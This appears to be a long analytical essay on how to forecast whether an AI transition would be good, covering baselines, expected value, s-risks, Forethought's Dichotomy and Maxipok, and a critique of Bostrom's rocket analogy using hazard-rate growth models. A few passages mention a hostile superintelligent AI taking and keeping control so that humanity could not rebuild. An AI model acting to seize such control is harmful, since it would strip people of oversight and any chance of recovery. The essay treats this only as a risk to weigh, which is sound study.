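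The question of whose interests count also applies to machines. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends giving significant probability to the claim that some present AI systems have wellbeing, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them. If machines do have wellbeing, a transition that makes people rich by mistreating billions of them could be good for humanity and bad overall. Forecasters should therefore say if their estimates cover only benefits and harms to humans.

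### The future without the transition

Life after the transition should be compared with what life would have been like without it, not with life today, because the economy, the population and technology would have changed anyway. EPA similarly defines the baseline of an analysis as the best assessment of how the world would develop without the proposed action, and warns that this differs from the world before the action.

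Deaths show how much the two comparisons can differ. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) reports that 63 million people died in 2025 and that the yearly number will keep rising for decades as the population ages. Suppose that deaths in some later year would reach 90 million without the transition but only 70 million with it. Measured against the right baseline, which is the same year without the transition, the transition would have prevented 20 million deaths, although a comparison with 2025 would make it appear to have caused 7 million.

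The error can also make the transition look better than it is. If ordinary medicine would have cured a cancer by 2060 and AI cures it in 2040, the benefit is the cures between 2040 and 2060, because later patients would have been cured anyway. EPA tells analysts not to assume rapid innovation in one industry while ignoring it in others. Anyone who credits AI with a century of discoveries should ask which of them people would have made without it.

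Bostrom argues that the dangers of not building superintelligence should also count. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity faces a continuing risk of catastrophe that new technologies seem likely to increase. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will also die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, where declining to play is safe. This is a fair correction, but it does not show that superintelligence is worth building now or that its current developers should build it.

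The baseline also includes the AI that people have already built. Bostrom notes that systems short of superintelligence could help people make new bioweapons or run swarms of armed drones. Stopping all further progress would leave those dangers in place. But medicine might also improve without the transition, which would reduce how much the transition could add. If the death rate fell by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose existing people to about as much risk of death as waiting 9.5 years at today's rate (five years at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it).

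Nobody knows which of these futures would occur. EPA recommends several baselines when no single one is reasonable. It used them in 2019 when it repealed a rule on protected waters without knowing how many states would keep the old standard. In an earlier edition of the guidelines, EPA (2017) also described a way to compare a policy with a whole range of baselines, each with its probability, and to report the chance of a net benefit. Suppose a forecaster values the transition at 40 on some agreed scale, with its own risks already included, and sees three possible futures without it:

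| Future without the transition | Probability | Value | Gain from the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress continues | 30% | 60 | −20 |
| Living standards stall | 50% | 30 | +10 |
| Another technology causes a collapse | 20% | 0 | +40 |

The average gain is 0.3 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = +7, and the transition beats the baseline in 70% of cases. Now suppose the forecaster learns that a collapse is less likely, and so lowers its probability from 20% to 5% and raises that of ordinary progress from 30% to 45%. The average becomes −9 + 5 + 2 = −2, a loss instead of a gain, although nothing about AI has changed.

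The alternative can also be a slower, more careful transition, as it was for Ben, but the EPA warns analysts against combining results from different baselines. Someone would make this mistake by measuring the benefits of AI against a world that never gets it, and the risks against a careful transition with hardly any risk.

### Adding gains and losses

After the forecaster's revision, the transition in the example still beats the baseline 55% of the time, yet it loses on average. "Probably good" and "good in expectation" can come apart much further than that. The figures below are gains and losses against the baseline:

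| Transition | Possible outcomes | Probably good? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −100 | Yes | 7 − 30 = −23 |
| B | 40% chance of +100, 60% chance of −10 | No | 40 − 6 = +34 |

Transition A might have a 70% chance of bringing most people a modest improvement, but carry a serious risk of disaster. Transition B might have a 40% chance of bringing an enormous gain in medicine and wealth, and otherwise bring some lasting disruption. Someone who asks whether the Singularity is more likely than not to benefit humanity is asking about the probability of a benefit. Someone deciding whether to go ahead usually needs the expected value, which also accounts for how much each outcome matters.

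Expected value is easiest to defend for gambles that people repeat, since gains and losses then tend to average out. Humanity may go through the transition only once, which is a reason to choose the scores carefully. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, although it leaves their expected lifespan unchanged. They evidently value later years less than earlier ones. One standard formula makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to a power. With a power of 0.74, which follows from a figure Bostrom takes from health economics, a doubled life is worth about 1.67 times as much, so a person would need at least a 60% chance of doubling to accept the gamble.

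A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose one person in ten gains 100 and the other nine lose 5 each. The total is +55, although 90% of people are worse off. A change passes the usual economic test if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Here the winner could pay each loser 6 and keep 46. Even if AI makes humanity richer on average, whether most people benefit will depend on ownership, taxes and political power.

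Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the worst off. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a risky transition and more to gain, so this weighting favours an earlier one. The result depends on who counts as badly off. If dying before 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little, young people have the stronger claim, and they can wait for a later transition. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems to offer little mainly because of illness and loss, which the transition might remove.

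A simple sum of expected deaths among existing people also leaves out whether the deaths are correlated. It gives the same total, about 820 million, for a 10% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 10% of people die. On an impersonal view, the chance of universal death is far worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Many people would also object to the certain deaths, because some people would die so that others could benefit.

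### Where good begins

"Good" can mean better than the baseline, better than extinction, or close to the best that humanity could achieve. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi of Forethought, describes a future that meets the first two standards but can fall far short of the third. In "Common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, war has ended, and nature has recovered. Almost anyone would call this good. But Forethought counts roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. If each could support just one happy person, Common-sense utopia would contain only one hundred-billionth of the possible happy lives. On a scale that simply adds up lives, it would be nearly worthless compared with the best possible future, even though it would be one of the greatest improvements in history over the baseline.

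To judge net benefit, the baseline should be set at zero. Surveys that offer answers from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" let each respondent choose some other zero point. A fixed scale is still useful for comparing outcomes, and the forum version of Forethought's *No easy eutopia* builds one from gambles. On this scale, the best future is more than twice as good as another future if a gamble with equal chances of the best future and early extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the other future. This sets extinction at zero.

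The scale also continues below zero. Sotala and Gloor start from the idea that some fates are worse than death. In a study they cite, most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, and being unable to leave bed as worse than death. These patients were mostly imagining such conditions, so Sotala and Gloor also point to people who have chosen euthanasia. They then extend the idea to civilisations. If each mainly happy life counts as +1, each mainly unhappy life as −1, and nonexistence as 0, a world of four billion happy and six billion unhappy people scores −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world.

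A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the danger of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. People with different values would rank such outcomes differently. A classical utilitarian, who adds happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept terrible suffering if it came with even more happiness, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Both would want to avoid a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones forever.

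Sotala and Gloor also make the much more speculative claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. But even a small probability of an s-risk can make the expected value negative. A transition with a 90% chance of +10, a 9% chance of 0 and a 1% chance of −1,000 has an expected value of −1. A forecaster who treats extinction as the worst case would leave out the −1,000 outcome and get a positive expected value.

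Many outcomes are very bad but not worse than extinction. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens then. The last column below shows how a person-affecting view applies to each class.

| Class | What happens | Effect on people alive now |
|---|---|---|
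| Extinction | Humanity dies out before maturity | Terrible if sudden, perhaps slight if births dwindle over centuries |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Possibly none, since life may go on as it is |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair | Anything from misery to a long and happy life |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Possibly none, if the ruin comes late |

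The second class complicates the baseline. If progress never resumed, the golden age that Vinge imagined without a Singularity would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Someone with an impersonal view could therefore regard a permanent ban on advanced AI as a disaster, while someone with a person-affecting view could find life under it quite comfortable.

A rich but unconscious future is a good test of any standard of benefit. Suppose that machines inherit the economy, settle thousands of star systems and make discoveries beyond human understanding, but feel nothing, and no conscious beings remain. In Bostrom's scheme, this is a flawed realisation, though it would be a great success by any measure of wealth or knowledge. It is worth nothing if value lies in conscious experience, but it could be worth a great deal if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants and a machine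 can want things without feeling anything. According to *AI Wellbeing*, people may never know whether wellbeing requires consciousness. On a person-affecting view, the verdict depends instead on how the last humans fared. If they lived for a thousand happy years and chose to have no children, the transition was good for them.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

These distinctions would matter less if nearly every future were either excellent or close to worthless, because a forecaster would then need to know little beyond the probability of an excellent one. Along these lines, Bostrom has suggested maximising the probability of any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Forethought uses the name Dichotomy for the claim that futures fall into two such groups whatever people do, and examines three arguments for it.

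The most intuitive argument is that a decent civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. On this view, people eventually run out of luxuries they want, so once they are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good will direct most of their spending. Forethought replies that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to be richer than everyone else, and that people may sincerely pursue the wrong ideals, for example by building endless temples. An immortal dictator could also learn what is good without caring about it.

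Others argue that value has a ceiling and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it, which Common-sense utopia makes plausible. But suffering does not seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then fall anywhere below the ceiling. If Common-sense utopia were near the ceiling, even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of the worst possible future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, a result few defenders of Dichotomy would welcome.

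The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that everything else is worth nearly nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin, and Forethought remains agnostic. In support of the idea, Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life, and more than half of the respondents in one survey rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Against it, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too.

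The paper's best argument against Dichotomy, which does not depend on any of this, is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If those who use them well control 30%, the future could be about 30% as good as the best possible one, and any other share is possible too. Such a division might last, because a group could use AI to enforce its laws indefinitely, and a settled star system might be very hard to conquer.

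Forethought's example of a world government shows how Maxipok can then go wrong. Terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make all later life 5% worse. With the undamaged future at 100, doing nothing is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the government is worth 95. In general, if *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the average value of the future when people avoid it, and the subscripts *b* and *x* stand for the baseline and the action, the action's benefit is

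(*P*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>)*K*<sub>*b*</sub> + *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>).

The first term is the gain from greater safety, here +1. The second is the change in the quality of a surviving future, here −5. Someone who looks only at the risk of catastrophe misses the second term.

A commenter under the forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, objected that most lasting mistakes that people can predict would leave less than 10% of the possible value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Forethought's own *Is eutopia the default outcome* gives this some support. It treats the value of a future as a product of many factors, so a civilisation that scores 80% on each of ten factors achieves only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of the possible value. But the objection defends Maxipok by counting worlds that most people would be delighted to live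 in as catastrophes, which makes the word useless for anyone asking whether life will be better than the baseline.

A yes-or-no forecast is therefore risky. Suppose the future is equally likely to achieve 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the possible value. The chance of a good future is 80% if "good" begins at 20%, but 40% if it begins at 60%. Under Dichotomy, moving that threshold would hardly change the forecast, because almost no futures lie between the two groups. If Dichotomy is false, a forecaster has to state the threshold, and should preferably give probabilities for several levels of value.

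### Uncertainty about values

Few people are certain which moral view is right. Averaging the views, as one averages over outcomes, requires a common unit. Ana and Ben, who disagreed only about how bad extinction would be, scored it at −50 and −200 and got expected values of +4 and −11. Someone who finds both views equally plausible gets an average of −3.5.

That result assumes that a long and healthy life for everyone, which both score at +10, is equally valuable on both views. One could instead assume that extinction is equally bad on both, which means multiplying Ana's scores by four. Her total becomes +16 and the average becomes (16 − 11)/2 = +2.5, so the choice of units has changed the verdict from bad to good. Forethought lists several such methods and finds no consensus on which is correct, or on whether such comparisons mean anything. Some of them let the view with the highest stakes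 dominate the rest, however improbable that view is. Reporting a separate verdict for each view is safer, because readers can see whether the choice between views changes the verdict, and why.

### A question two people could both answer

The four choices can go into the question itself. The phrases in brackets are one way of making them:

> Assume the transition begins before 2100. Consider [everyone alive when it begins], give [equal weight to equal gains and losses], and look [1,000 years ahead]. Compare the result with a future in which [nobody builds AI more capable than the best of 2026, while other technologies and dangers develop as they otherwise would]. What is the probability that the transition turns out better? Is it better on average, after weighting every gain and loss by its probability and including any outcome worse than extinction?

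An outcome counts as "good" here if it is better than the baseline, and the two final questions separate "probably good" from "good in expectation". If Ana and Ben agree on the brackets and on each outcome's score, any remaining disagreement is about what will happen, and evidence can bear on it. To include later generations, Ben can change the first bracket to "everyone who will ever live" and extend the period. Ana can answer that question too, even if she thinks it is the wrong one.

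## Testing the rocket analogy

Once the question is defined, a forecaster needs a model of how civilisation might reach each outcome. A popular one compares civilisation to a rocket that must escape Earth's gravity or fall back. If the comparison is right, slowing down is dangerous, and the odds of a good outcome depend mainly on whether humanity keeps advancing. But the comparison depends on several assumptions about risk, each of which needs testing.

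### The rocket, the aeroplane and the orbit

Bostrom drew the comparison in section 3.4 of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time before the weather destroys it, and it can coast in space for a very long time. In midair it can do neither, because it will soon run out of fuel. If it slowed to a hover, it could stay in one place for longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster for a while and reach space.

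Bostrom thinks humanity is in midair, like the rocket, and should seek a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. Such a trajectory has a high chance of reaching technological maturity without an existential catastrophe. He does not conclude that faster is always safer. Engineers can work out how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but Bostrom says that nobody knows how to minimise existential risk. Even for real rockets, more thrust isn't always better. The Space Shuttle throttled back its engines while the pressure of the air on it was greatest. Aschenbrenner goes further in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is growth that leads to safety".

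In *Modernity as a runway*, Karlsson (2013) uses an aeroplane instead of a rocket. The plane began to roll at the industrial revolution, and it gathers speed as people use up resources and fill the air with waste. It can take off into a spacefaring civilisation without scarcity, brake to a sustainable way of life, or run off the end of the runway. Mist hides how much runway is left, and nobody knows whether the plane can fly, because this is its only journey. V1, or decision speed, is the speed beyond which pilots can no longer stop in time. After V1 they take off even with a failed engine, because a damaged plane in the air may still be able to land.

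An aeroplane can brake safely until it reaches a speed called V1, but a rocket in midair cannot return to the pad. In Bostrom's analogy, then, humanity has already passed its V1. Karlsson believed in 2013 that humanity was only approaching V1, but doubted that seven billion people could agree to stop. Taking off might not work either, because what Karlsson meant by it probably requires a space elevator, which may be impossible to build.

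LePoire (2018), in *Rocketing to Energy Sustainability*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, changes the rocket's destination to a stable orbit, which represents an advanced society running on renewable or nuclear energy. The launch pad is the old farming society that lived on sunlight, fossil fuel is the propellant, and lift-off came with the Second World War. LePoire contrasts this plan with a direct flight to the Moon or a planet, which resembles Kurzweil's ever-accelerating change because it uses all the fuel in one dash with no stable stop on the way. Orbit is also easier to reach than escaping Earth's gravity, since it requires a speed of about 8 kilometres per second instead of 11. If civilisation has a stable state like orbit, people could become safe without going through the Singularity, and then take their time deciding whether to go further.

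### Escape or collapse in numbers

A simple model makes the analogy precise. Suppose that each year civilisation has a chance *e* of reaching lasting safety and a chance *c* of collapsing, and otherwise carries on as before. Let *P* be the chance that it eventually escapes. It either escapes this year or gets through the year with nothing decided and faces the same odds again, so

*P* = *e* + (1 − *e* − *c*)*P*, which gives *P* = *e*/(*e* + *c*).

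With *e* at 2% and *c* at 0.5%, *P* is 2/2.5, or 80%. Only the ratio of *e* to *c* matters:

| Change | *e* | *c* | Chance of escape | Average wait for either result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.5% | 80% | 40 years |
| Both double | 4% | 1% | 80% | 20 years |
| Only *e* doubles | 4% | 0.5% | 89% | 22 years |
| *e* doubles and *c* triples | 4% | 1.5% | 73% | 18 years |

If everything happens twice as fast, civilisation reaches an outcome in half the time, with the same odds. People who want to speed up usually assume that doing so would increase progress towards safety more than it would increase danger, and people who want to slow down assume the reverse. Hovering means setting *e* to zero, which makes *P* zero as well, however small *c* is.

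The final step may itself be dangerous. Suppose that crossing the threshold to safety, perhaps by switching on the first superintelligent system, carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. The chance of success in the first case then falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Halving the risk at the threshold to 10% would raise the chance of success to 72%, slightly more than doubling *e* would (71%). But delay also adds risk. If preparing more carefully halved *e*, the risk at the threshold would have to fall from 20% to 4% to keep the chance of success at 64%.

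Collapse may also not be final. If we ignore the threshold danger and assume that a fallen civilisation has a 50% chance of recovering and trying again at the original odds, then *P* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × *P*, so *P* = 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Doubling *e* gives the same gain, because a collapse that is final only half the time does as much damage as one that is half as likely.

### When danger depends on the level of technology

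In reality *e* and *c* would change as technology advanced. The chance *c* is a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. When a hazard rate varies, the cumulative risk *X* is the area under its graph against time. The chance of surviving the whole period is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A steady hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to *X* = 1 after a thousand years, which leaves a 37% chance of survival, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, *X* never exceeds 0.144, and the chance of surviving forever is 87%. So long-term survival requires a hazard that keeps falling, and falls fast enough that *X* stays below some limit. If the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, *X* grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

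State risk is danger that grows the longer we stay in a condition, such as living among armed nuclear missiles. Transition risk is danger that comes from making a change, however long we wait first. The rocket's danger is state risk, because every second in midair uses up fuel.

The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner worked out what this implies for growth in a paper for the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2025. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the next stretch of progress would take 50 years at a hazard of 0.2% a year, which adds 0.1 to *X*. At twice the speed it takes 25 years and adds 0.05. Adding up all the levels gives

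*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the hazard at that level and d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. A higher speed makes the fraction smaller at every level. If the hazard never falls far enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain whether people hurry or not. Slowing down therefore never improves the chance of long-term survival in this model. It either lowers the chance or leaves it at zero.

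Stopping completely is worst, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Going back wouldn't help either, even though life in 1924 may have been safer. The world would have to live through industrialisation and the nuclear standoffs again, and if it kept going back, something would eventually go wrong.

People living through an acceleration would face more danger in their lifetimes, because dangerous technologies would arrive sooner, while the benefit would go to later generations, who would live through fewer dangerous years. In their slides for the meeting, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) suggest that growth may only appear risky for this reason, but add that concern for the short term can still justify slowing down. Contrary to the usual positions, a person-affecting view may therefore give existing people good reason to prefer slower progress, while an impersonal view favours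 speed, provided that danger depends only on the level of technology.

The formula doesn't explain why advanced technology would ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic explanation is that safety is a luxury. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the goods. A rich one gains little from more goods and has a more valuable future to protect, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, like pollution in many developing economies, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Whether it falls fast enough depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Long-term survival is possible only if *γ* is greater than 1, which means the value of consumption has a ceiling, however rich people become.

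The simulation sets *γ* at 1.5 and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. So even in this model, which favours speed, a leap that brought a one-off danger of a little over 1% would do more harm than good.

The result also applies only if everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>, so that protection improves with time rather than with technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, *X* is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. An explosion in AI would probably be closer to this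 example than to a uniform speedup, since parliaments and treaty negotiations would not speed up as much as software.

### When danger depends on speed

Some dangers come from developing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model these with a yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies this hazard by 2<sup>*ζ*</sup> but halves the years needed for a given amount of progress, so the total danger over those years changes by a factor of 2<sup>*ζ*−1</sup>. The total falls to 71% of its original value if *ζ* is 0.5, stays the same if *ζ* is 1, and doubles if *ζ* is 2.

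The middle case resembles Russian roulette, a comparison the economist Charles Jones has used for risky technologies. Each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous however quickly the player pulls, so pace doesn't matter. But stopping early helps because it avoids the remaining pulls, whereas under pure state risk stopping is the worst choice. Danger grows faster than speed if haste causes mistakes, for instance if a laboratory with half as long to test a system misses more than twice as many faults.

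Good policy can partly offset the effect of speed. Monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against many risky experiments at once, so a society running more of them has more reason to pay for it. Safety equipment lacks this advantage because each laboratory needs its own. The paper acknowledges that its formula exaggerates the advantage, and concludes only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

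Real danger is probably a mixture. Suppose that *e* is 2% multiplied by speed, where today's speed is 1, and that *c* has a fixed part of 0.3% and another part of 0.2% multiplied by the square of speed:

| Speed | *e* | *c* | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.35% | 74% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 1.22 (the best) | 2.45% | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.1% | 78% |
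| 4 | 8% | 3.5% | 70% |

The best speed lies between zero and the fastest possible. In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state a more general result of this kind, that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Knowing that the best speed is above zero does not tell anyone whether the present speed is too low or too high. In the table, for example, a world already moving at speed 4 should slow down by more than two thirds. A business blog post, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes their finding that the safest rate stays positive as long as any state risk exists, but the finding doesn't support the post's lesson that people should outrun risk instead of waiting for it to pass.

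Slowing down is also different from hovering, so the rocket analogy is no objection to a plan that deliberately slows AI but still lets it advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed such a plan. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), it would still involve economic growth "roughly doubling every year" and would feel faster than any period in history.

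### A plateau that lasts

Bostrom's argument assumes there is no safe altitude between the launch pad and space, but civilisation may be able to level off at a relatively safe stage of development. Any constant risk of destruction would end it eventually, though that could take a very long time. At a risk of 0.5% a year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 140 years, and at 0.001% a year, about 69,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural disasters is below one in 870,000 per year. A plateau with an annual risk of 0.001% would be close to perfect safety for everyone alive today, although staying there could still forfeit most of what an impersonal view values.

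The hazard on a plateau might also keep falling. Stagnation in the growth model stops all technology, including vaccines and research on avoiding nuclear war, but people who want to pause frontier AI rarely want to stop those as well. Pausing AI alone can therefore be safe even if stopping everything is fatal, because safety work can continue. If that work halved an annual hazard of 0.1% every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be 87%, as in the earlier example.

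Others doubt that any plateau could last. *The Ball Comes to Rest* (2025) argues that modernity must end because it depends on exploiting things that exist only once, and that people's inability to see why is no evidence that it can continue. If so, civilisation will come down whether it keeps climbing or levels off, and the sensible aim is a soft landing. LePoire takes the shortage of fossil fuel just as seriously, but points out that wind and solar power get cheaper each time production doubles, though they need storage and a better grid. Sunlight won't run out on any timescale that matters, so the case for an inevitable end has to rest on minerals, soil and living things.

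A plateau also needs enforcement. Karlsson asks what sort of authority could stop unsustainable ways of life from reappearing. A permanent limit on AI would face the same difficulty, since one country could end the plateau for everyone by breaking the limit. A ten-year pause would be much easier to enforce than a permanent halt.

### Rising again after a collapse

Unlike a crashed rocket, a collapsed civilisation might be rebuilt by its survivors. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation can cause its own collapse. By this definition, a recovered civilisation is like a rocket in midair again, which could either escape or crash.

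Whether it could get even that far depends partly on what the first civilisation used up. Commenters argued about this in 2009 under rwallace's *Why safety is not safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One thought that rebuilding industry might be impossible, because the minerals near the surface are gone and mining the rest takes modern machines. Another replied that iron and copper remain usable after people have built things with them, so the ruins would be better ore than any natural deposit. A third answered that use scatters metals, and that collecting them again takes energy. The second commenter seems right about steel in buildings and bridges, at least until it rusts. But nobody can salvage coal or oil that has been burned, and a society without them would have to industrialise on wood, water and wind, or preserve enough knowledge to make solar panels.

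Labour could also be scarce, since a population of subsistence farmers might have few people to spare for research. A commenter argued that even 2% would be enough to keep technology advancing. Progress can continue in a poor, divided society, as it did after the fall of Rome, when Europeans adopted better harnesses, better ploughs and nailed horseshoes. No one knows whether such a society could reach nuclear power or computers without cheap fossil fuel.

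The value of extra attempts depends on the odds of each one. If each attempt has an 80% chance of escape and the chance of recovery after a failure is 50%, one extra attempt raises the total chance of escape from 80% to 88%, and an unlimited number raises it only to 89%. If each attempt instead has a 20% chance and recovery a 90% chance, one extra attempt raises the total from 20% to 34%, and an unlimited number raises it to 71%. Anyone that pessimistic about the present attempt should want to leave coal in the ground for later ones.

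Recovery also depends on the kind of disaster. Survivors of a nuclear war or a plague could rebuild, but extinction would leave no survivors, and a hostile AI that kept control would prevent rebuilding. A forecaster should therefore give recovery less weight when the danger comes from the threshold. If the 20% threshold danger is always final and other collapses allow a 50% chance of recovery, the chance of success is 0.64/0.9, or 71%, instead of 89%.

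### Safety at the top

A rocket in space is safe because it no longer needs its engines to stay up, whereas an advanced civilisation might be safe for other reasons. Karlsson suggests that settlements beyond Earth would be a backup if disaster struck the planet, and that mature technology could deflect asteroids. Richer societies may also spend more on safety, as in the Kuznets curve. But distance protects people better against asteroids and plagues than against a hostile superintelligence, which could travel wherever settlers could.

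The "time of perils" hypothesis is that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period that will be followed by safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede Thorstad's point that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Their own defence works only if *γ* is greater than 1, which matches much of the economic evidence, and if governments respond well.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which growth never leads to safety. If transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the extinction hazard. In one version, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to it each year. In another, the hazard approaches a ceiling, and a planner whose risk aversion is greater than 1 would accept very little danger, however much AI sped up growth. Risk aversion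 plays the same role here as *γ* does in the growth paper. People whose wants are nearly satisfied will give up a lot of wealth for safety, but for the same reason they gain little from the extra wealth that AI could bring.

Rough odds are still possible. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether to speed up science, gives a 25% chance that domain experts are right about the scale of danger in a coming time of perils, a 50% chance that science can still affect when that period begins, and a 50% chance that faster science cannot get humanity through it sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science makes matters worse in this way. The figure rests partly on a judgement about fundamental biology, so it would need adjusting for AI. But the method is useful because it breaks a dispute about whether progress is safe into three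 smaller questions.

Reaching maturity would not guarantee a good outcome either. A rocket either escapes or crashes, but a mature civilisation could be a tyranny or, as Forethought argues, end up somewhere between the best and worst futures. A forecaster should therefore treat *P* as the chance of lasting survival and separately estimate how good that survival would be.

### Who is steering

A rocket has a flight plan and an aeroplane has two pilots, but Karlsson observes that civilisation depends on the wishes of billions of people, most of whom would reject both a full stop and a dash for space in favour of something in between. For an aeroplane on a runway, the middle course may be the worst, because it uses up the remaining runway without reaching take-off speed.

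The growth paper assumes more control over policy than anyone has. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader passed on Carl Shulman's objection that it treats policy as "a global collective utility-maximizing decision". The paper cites an estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or around a millionth of world output. The paper argues that this greatly understates the effort, because it omits the cost of regulations and of measures aimed at smaller disasters. But it acknowledges that bad policy could cancel or even reverse the benefit of speed.

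Competition is one way policy could fail. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes doom more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size. So *e* and *c* depend partly on competition, and a forecaster who treats them as fixed will miss how much commitments between firms, or rules on their resources, might change them.

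### The case against caution, and the urn

rwallace's post argues against caution without equations. It opens in 3009 with a librarian, travelling by horse and cart, who has read of an age when people flew to the Moon and wants to know what ended it. He finds no trace of a great disaster because none occurred. Progress simply stopped, and much later the species died out as the Sun grew hotter.

China is the historical example. Its fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century but had vanished by the sixteenth, for reasons historians still dispute. Their quiet disappearance did more to end China's advance than wars and plagues had. Other civilisations kept advancing, but a globalised world may soon have no others. The chance to settle space may therefore be brief, and nobody knows whether it would return. Rwallace blames a bias toward noticing violent dangers, even imaginary ones, and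 overlooking the slow danger of never developing what we need.

The warning is partly fair, since a permanent halt is fatal in the model too. But China later recovered its technological strength, so the example shows a long delay rather than a permanent halt. We can also learn little from it about the speed of AI in 2026, when stagnation is hardly the immediate danger. A commenter on the post replied with the key point that the choice between safety and technology depends on what can be built and in what order. If the first superintelligent AI could quickly take control, it would be more important to build it right than to build it soon.

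Bostrom later gave the opposite warning. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not drawn one yet, but that may be luck. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to make. If anyone could have built one by baking sand in a microwave oven, cities might not have survived the discovery.

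Suppose that humanity must make a hundred draws to reach safety, and that each ball has a 0.2% chance of being black. As in the Russian roulette case, the chance of getting through is the same whether the draws take twenty years or two hundred: 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or 82%. But the order of the draws can matter. If one of the balls is a protective invention that halves the danger of every later draw, drawing it first raises the chance to about 90%, whereas drawing it last makes no difference.

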